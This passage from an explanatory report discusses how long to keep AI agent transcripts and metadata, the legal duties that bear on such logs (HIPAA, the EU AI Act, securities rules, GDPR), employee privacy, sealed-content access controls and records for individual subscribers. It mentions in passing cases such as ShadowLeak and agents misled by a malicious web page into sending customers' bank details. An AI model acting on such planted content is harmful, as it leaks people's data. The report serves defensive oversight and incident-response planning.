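| The same transcript, with the HIPAA settings | 30 days | Gone |
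| Transcript, cloud session | No default limit | Available unless the clerk deleted the session |
| Telemetry | Whatever the company chose | Depends on the company |

The 180-day window therefore applies to the wrong record, because the audit log export would not show what the assistant read or sent. The transcripts could show this, but with a 30-day limit they would have expired 15 days earlier.

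A third retention period applies to developers who use Anthropic's API. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* states that Anthropic normally deletes their inputs and outputs within 30 days. That rule does not determine how long a Cowork transcript is kept. For ordinary chats on Enterprise, Anthropic says a custom retention period runs from the last activity. Under a 30-day limit, a clerk who reopened a chat on day 20 would therefore extend its retention to day 50.

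If a company must keep transcripts after the retention period ends or a user deletes them, Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* advises exporting them as they are collected. It suggests storing each exported record with its source, the query that produced it, the time and a hash. The API does not return a total, so the company should also log where each export started and ended and how many records it contained. If the company does not need to keep transcripts longer, Anthropic recommends against keeping a second copy.

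Changing the retention setting can destroy evidence. If an Owner shortens the period, the API immediately stops returning older local transcripts, and lengthening it again does not bring them back. The setting also covers the whole organization, with a minimum of 30 days, so if the legal department wants chats deleted after 30 days, the accounts department loses its local transcripts after 30 days too. A company that wants to keep agent transcripts longer than chats has to export the transcripts.

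The delays in known incidents suggest a minimum period for keeping records. Services Australia heard about the access to its portal after 83 days. The hackers in the 2023 Exchange case had been in some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and OpenAI confirmed its fix for ShadowLeak 11 weeks after Radware reported the flaw. Keeping records for 180 days would have covered all three cases, but 30 days would have been too short for any of them. Some flaws last longer, as Copilot's logging errors may have done, so no fixed period will cover every case. Keeping transcripts for six months and metadata for a year or more would be a reasonable starting point for an agent that can send files.

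### Legal duties

Several laws require organizations to keep logs, but few of them apply to an assistant that sorts invoices. Whether a law applies usually depends on the organization's business or the purpose of the software.

HIPAA's Security Rule applies to US health insurers, most healthcare providers and contractors that handle patient data for them. They must have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic health information. A separate provision requires regular review of records such as audit logs, so keeping a log that nobody reads does not satisfy the rule. The rule does not list the fields a log must have or state how long to keep each entry. HIPAA's six-year retention period covers required documentation, such as policies and written records of assessments, but many organizations also apply it to logs as a precaution.

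The rule covers a hospital clerk's assistant if the invoices contain patient information, but not the same assistant at a furniture wholesaler. Anthropic's 30-day limit for customers with its HIPAA settings is a product setting, not a legal period, and it means that transcripts are kept for the shortest time for some of the customers with the strictest duties. A hospital that decides it needs six months of transcripts has to copy them elsewhere every month. According to Anthropic, the contract that HIPAA requires with such a vendor also does not cover Cowork on a HIPAA-ready plan until the Primary Owner applies a specific configuration.

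The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic logging. Makers and the organizations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. High-risk uses include hiring, evaluating employees, credit scoring and certain safety functions. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

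An employer that sets a general office assistant to rank job applicants may make it high-risk under the Act, and can take on the maker's duties by changing the system's purpose in this way. Being an agent does not by itself make the assistant high-risk. Six months is between 181 and 184 days, so a company that waits six months to export a log kept for only 180 days will lose the earliest few days of records.

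Financial rules mostly concern the content of a message, whoever or whatever wrote it. Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4, securities brokers must keep communications about their business for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. They can use storage that prevents changes, or a system with an audit trail that lets them recreate an altered or deleted original. EU investment firms must keep communications about client orders for five years, or seven if the regulator asks. If a broker's AI assistant emails a client about a trade, the firm must keep that email. It is less clear whether the firm must also keep the prompt that produced it, and the rules do not plainly cover a tool call that only reads a file. Neither rule applies to the clerk's company, which trades no securities.

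General data protection law comes closest to the clerk's case. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Where possible, the notice should describe the kinds of data and the approximate number of people affected. The GDPR does not require a transcript of every agent session, but a company that can't find out which file its assistant sent may have to warn every customer whose details the assistant could reach.

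### The privacy case against recording

The best argument against keeping transcripts also comes from the GDPR, which requires organizations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. A record of everything employees ask an assistant can include much that no investigator will need. An employee may ask for help with a letter about a medical appointment, a complaint about a manager or an application for another job, and six years is a long time for an employer to be able to read such requests.

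The record also contains customers' data. When the assistant read the file of bank details, the text was copied into the transcript. If the company exports its transcripts, its archive will hold a third copy. The log grows with every file that employees ask the assistant to read, and people who were never allowed to open those files may be able to read them there.

A collection like this attracts thieves. An attacker who steals one access key with permission to read user data could retrieve the whole organization's transcripts, far more than the clerk's assistant sent. Employees who fear being watched may also switch to personal accounts.

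Metadata reveals less than content but can still expose sensitive information. The path of a connected folder named "redundancies-spring" suggests job cuts before anyone opens a file. Anthropic warns that error messages can repeat part of the request that caused them, even when the customer has left content capture off. Timestamps alone can show when a person starts work, takes a break and stops.

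European law limits how an employer may use such material. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account, because the national courts had not examined whether he was told in advance about the nature and extent of the monitoring, or whether less intrusive means would have been enough. In Germany, an elected works council generally has a say before an employer introduces technology capable of monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. Employers in Europe who record what agents do will often also need to assess the risks to employees in writing. US law gives employers more freedom, though New York, for example, requires written notice of electronic monitoring.

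These objections are strong enough to rule out unlimited recording that any manager can browse, but they are weaker against a limited record kept for security. The clerk also has an interest in the transcript, because without it the email log shows only the clerk's name. The customers whose bank details leaked would presumably accept a second copy of those details in a well-protected log if it meant the company warned them on the first day. Metadata is probably enough for an assistant that can do little harm.

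### Sealed content

A company can reduce the conflict by treating metadata and content differently. It would always record the metadata and let the security team search it. It would also store the content, but opening a transcript would require a stated reason and a second person's approval. Each time someone opened one, the system would record it in a log that person couldn't change.

Anthropic's products support part of this. Each request to the Compliance API creates an entry in the Activity Feed that identifies the key used but not the person, so five investigators who share one key would be indistinguishable. Each should have a separate key, and the company should send the entries to a SIEM that the investigators don't control. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* says that on its developer service, the feed records who turned the API off, even though other recording then stops, and setting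 an alert on that entry would take almost no effort.

The vendor's employees are harder to supervise. Anthropic has a program that logs when its staff manually view a customer's content, but a June 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Access Transparency* lists Cowork among the products the program doesn't cover. A Cowork customer can log access by its own readers but has to rely on its contract with Anthropic where access by Anthropic's staff is concerned.

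Sealing the content makes alerts harder to produce, because the rule for the invoice case depends on which file the assistant opened and who received the email. Software could check both at the moment of the action and save only the results. The security team would see "10:42, email sent, outside recipient, first contact, attachment from a restricted folder", without the address or the file's name. If that entry looked suspicious, the team could ask to open the transcript. The software that produces the labels would still handle the content, so it would need protection too.

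Before employees use the agent, the company should tell them what it records, who can open the records and for what reasons, and that it will not use transcripts to measure their productivity. If somebody opens an employee's transcript, the company should tell the employee afterward unless this would damage an investigation. If the company also published how many transcripts it opened each year, and why, employees could check that it had kept its word.

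### Individual subscribers

A person who pays for their own subscription has no administrator, security team or SIEM. Anthropic's individual plans include Cowork but not its telemetry or the Compliance API. The subscriber's evidence is the session history, stored on their computer or in their account, and whatever the connected services recorded.

Most subscribers need a page that lists what the agent sent, bought, changed or deleted, rather than a stream of telemetry. Each entry should show the time, the recipient or item, and whether the subscriber approved the action. The software that runs the tools should write this list, not the model. Harmless steps, such as opening 40 invoices, could stay behind a link. Each entry should also link to what the agent had read shortly before, so that a subscriber who finds a strange email can see the invoice the agent read before sending it.

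Privacy is a smaller problem here because the subscriber is both the reader of the record and its main subject, though other people's emails and files may appear in it. Subscribers, but not the agent, should be able to download and delete the record. An intruder in the account should not be able to erase the history in one step, so a vendor could email the subscriber after a deletion and allow a few days to reverse it. This would fit within Anthropic's existing 30-day period for removing deleted chats.

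Subscribers also depend more than companies do on the vendor to report an attack. If a vendor finds a malicious web page that has misled its agents, it can search for the sessions that opened the page and write to the people affected. The message should identify the session, the agent's actions and the service it used, so the recipient knows whether to change a password or call a bank.
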